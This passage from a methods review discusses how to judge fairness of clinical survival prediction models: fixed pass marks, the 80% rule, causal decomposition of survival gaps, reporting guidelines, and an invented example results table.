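| Inadvisable | Measures of Keya and colleagues | too little validation in health care |
| Inadvisable | Equalized odds | unclear how to combine two error rates |
| Inadvisable | Gap in accuracy | a flawed model can score better than a correct one |

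The preprint by Matos and colleagues recommended subgroup net benefit only where the benefit of interest is true negatives, meaning people correctly left untreated. The later version recommended it more broadly.

The review based its verdicts on definitions and existing evidence and did not test the metrics on data. Its recommendation of the AUC gap also fits poorly with the argument for a minimum standard, and that gap depends on case mix as much as a C-index gap does. The verdict on survival measures is sound within its scope, but it leaves developers with few measures designed for survival models. They have to adapt the recommended measures, for example by calculating AUC and net benefit at a fixed horizon with censoring weights estimated in each group.

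### Fixed pass marks

Some audits pass or fail a model by a fixed limit, such as a difference of 0.05 between the groups' C-indices. A fixed limit doesn't account for case mix or chance. The perfect model in the age example would fail, with an expected gap of 0.14. If a model performs equally well in six groups and each C-index has a standard error of 0.03, the largest gap between any two groups will exceed 0.05 in about 85% of audits. A model with a true gap of 0.10 would still pass about a fifth of the time if one group had 20 events and the other had 500.

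The C-index can vary by more than the limit for reasons unrelated to demographic groups. Moayedikia and colleagues reported a C-index of 0.83 in their main analysis but above 0.90 at every center when they trained the model on the other centers, a difference of at least 0.07.

Another common limit is the 80% rule, which US employment regulators use as a rough sign of discrimination in hiring. It requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Matos and colleagues note that the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient to represent US law on disparate impact (harm to a protected group from a seemingly neutral practice).

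The rule suits medicine even less well. In the example by Foryciarz and colleagues, treatment is right for a fifth of one group and half of the other, so a doctor who makes only correct decisions gets a ratio of 0.4 and fails. If one applies the rule to accuracy, the result depends on whether one counts successes or failures. Suppose a model identifies 95% of future cancer deaths in one group and 80% in another. The ratio is 0.84, which passes, but the model misses 5% of deaths in the first group and 20% in the second, a ratio of 0.25, which fails. For the C-index, the rule is too lenient. If one group has a C-index of 0.62, the model could rank the other group at random and still pass, since 0.50/0.62 is 0.81.

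A better limit is based on the consequences of an error. A clinic can work out how many patients in each group would get the wrong treatment at a given level of miscalibration, and decide in advance how many it would accept. It can then use that number to set the margin for an equivalence test.

### Explaining a difference in survival

Measures that compare predictions with outcomes are valid tests of fairness only if the outcomes are a fair target. Matos and colleagues describe a US model that predicted future health costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had poorer access to care, so the model underestimated their needs relative to those of White patients. An audit that used cost as the outcome would have missed this.

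To split a survival gap into its causal parts, Plečko calculates average survival under imagined combinations of group characteristics:

Σ over z and w of S(t | a, z, w) · P(w | b, z) · P(z | c).

In the formula, z stands for age, sex and socioeconomic status, w for how ill patients are on arrival, and a, b and c each for a group. The formula gives the survival patients would have with the age, sex and socioeconomic status of group c, the illness on arrival typical of such patients in group b, and the survival of group a given all of these. Switching a, b and c from the first group to the second, one at a time, divides the gap between the groups into three parts, each equal to the change in survival at that step.

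For example, suppose 50% of one group and 30% of the other arrive severely ill, and severe illness raises six-month mortality from 5% to 20%. If the groups are otherwise alike, illness on arrival accounts for 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points of the difference in mortality.

Plečko used this method on 249,958 intensive care patients in Australia, of whom 10,436 were Indigenous. Survival was higher among non-Indigenous patients at first, but from about day 80 the difference was no longer statistically significant. The overall difference was small because large effects in opposite directions offset each other. More severe illness on arrival lowered Indigenous patients' survival by almost 3 percentage points at 50 days, and by more later. Differences in background raised their survival, probably because they were younger. The direct effect, which is the part of the difference that the recorded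 characteristics do not explain, also favored Indigenous patients.

A survival model could predict accurately and pass every calibration check for both groups even if patients in one group arrived sicker because of poor access to earlier care. Causal analysis can point to that problem, but it does not measure the model's errors, and its results depend on the assumed causes. Plečko acknowledges that living in a remote area could affect both how ill patients are and how long they survive. The direct effect may therefore reflect missing data and is not evidence that hospitals treat Indigenous patients better.

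### What guidance asks for and what authors report

TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, has 27 items. Developers are asked to consider underserved populations in 11 of them, according to Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues. Matos and colleagues find that such guidelines contain little advice on which fairness metrics to use.

Van Calster and colleagues give more specific advice about performance in general. Of the 32 measures they assessed for yes/no outcomes, only 17 both reward correct probabilities and focus clearly on either statistical performance or the value of decisions. The measures and plots they consider essential (AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit and a plot of predicted risks) can be used for a survival model at a fixed horizon if the analysis accounts for censoring. In a preprint, Matos and colleagues call for each group to have its own calibration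 plot and decision curve, which shows net benefit across a range of thresholds. They also want patients, carers and clinicians to help define fairness.

Published practice falls well short of this. Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, reviewed 45 highly cited papers, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. None used fairness metrics. In 13 of the 14 cardiovascular papers with data on race or ethnicity, a single racial or ethnic group made up more than half of the study population.

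The zero is partly due to a narrow definition of fairness metrics. Rountree and colleagues meant metrics such as equalized odds, and they found that comparing performance between groups, for example by AUC, was "somewhat common". Matos and colleagues treat a gap in AUC as a fairness metric and recommend it, but they advise against equalized odds. The more serious omission is that few authors discussed what the differences they found meant for fairness.

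A single table can hold most of what readers need to judge a model. This invented example is for a model of five-year risk with a treatment threshold of 10%. All measures use the same five-year limit, and the censoring weights come from each group separately. Brackets contain approximate 95% intervals.

| | Largest group | Middle group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
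| Observed events | 900 | 200 | 15 |
| Chance of staying in follow-up for five years | 80% (79 to 81) | 60% (58 to 62) | 50% (43 to 57) |
| Predicted five-year risk | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Observed five-year risk | 10.0% (9.4 to 10.7) | 12.5% (10.9 to 14.4) | 10.0% (6.0 to 16.6) |
| O/E ratio | 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07) | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) | 1.00 (0.60 to 1.66) |
| Calibration slope | 1.00 (0.91 to 1.09) | 0.95 (0.75 to 1.15) | 0.80 (−0.12 to 1.72) |
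| Within-group C-index | 0.75 (0.73 to 0.77) | 0.74 (0.70 to 0.78) | 0.70 (0.55 to 0.85) |
| IPA, own baseline | 10% (8 to 12) | 9% (5 to 13) | 4% (−12 to 20) |
| Net benefit per 1,000 | 36 (31 to 41) | 54 (41 to 68) | 25 (−16 to 66) |

The smallest group has the lowest C-index, but its intervals are too wide to show whether the model performs well or badly for that group. The clearest fault is that the model underestimates risk in the middle group, even though net benefit is highest there. Recalibration would correct the underestimation. The table should be accompanied by a calibration plot for each group, and also by the cross-group concordance values if the clinic plans to ration care.
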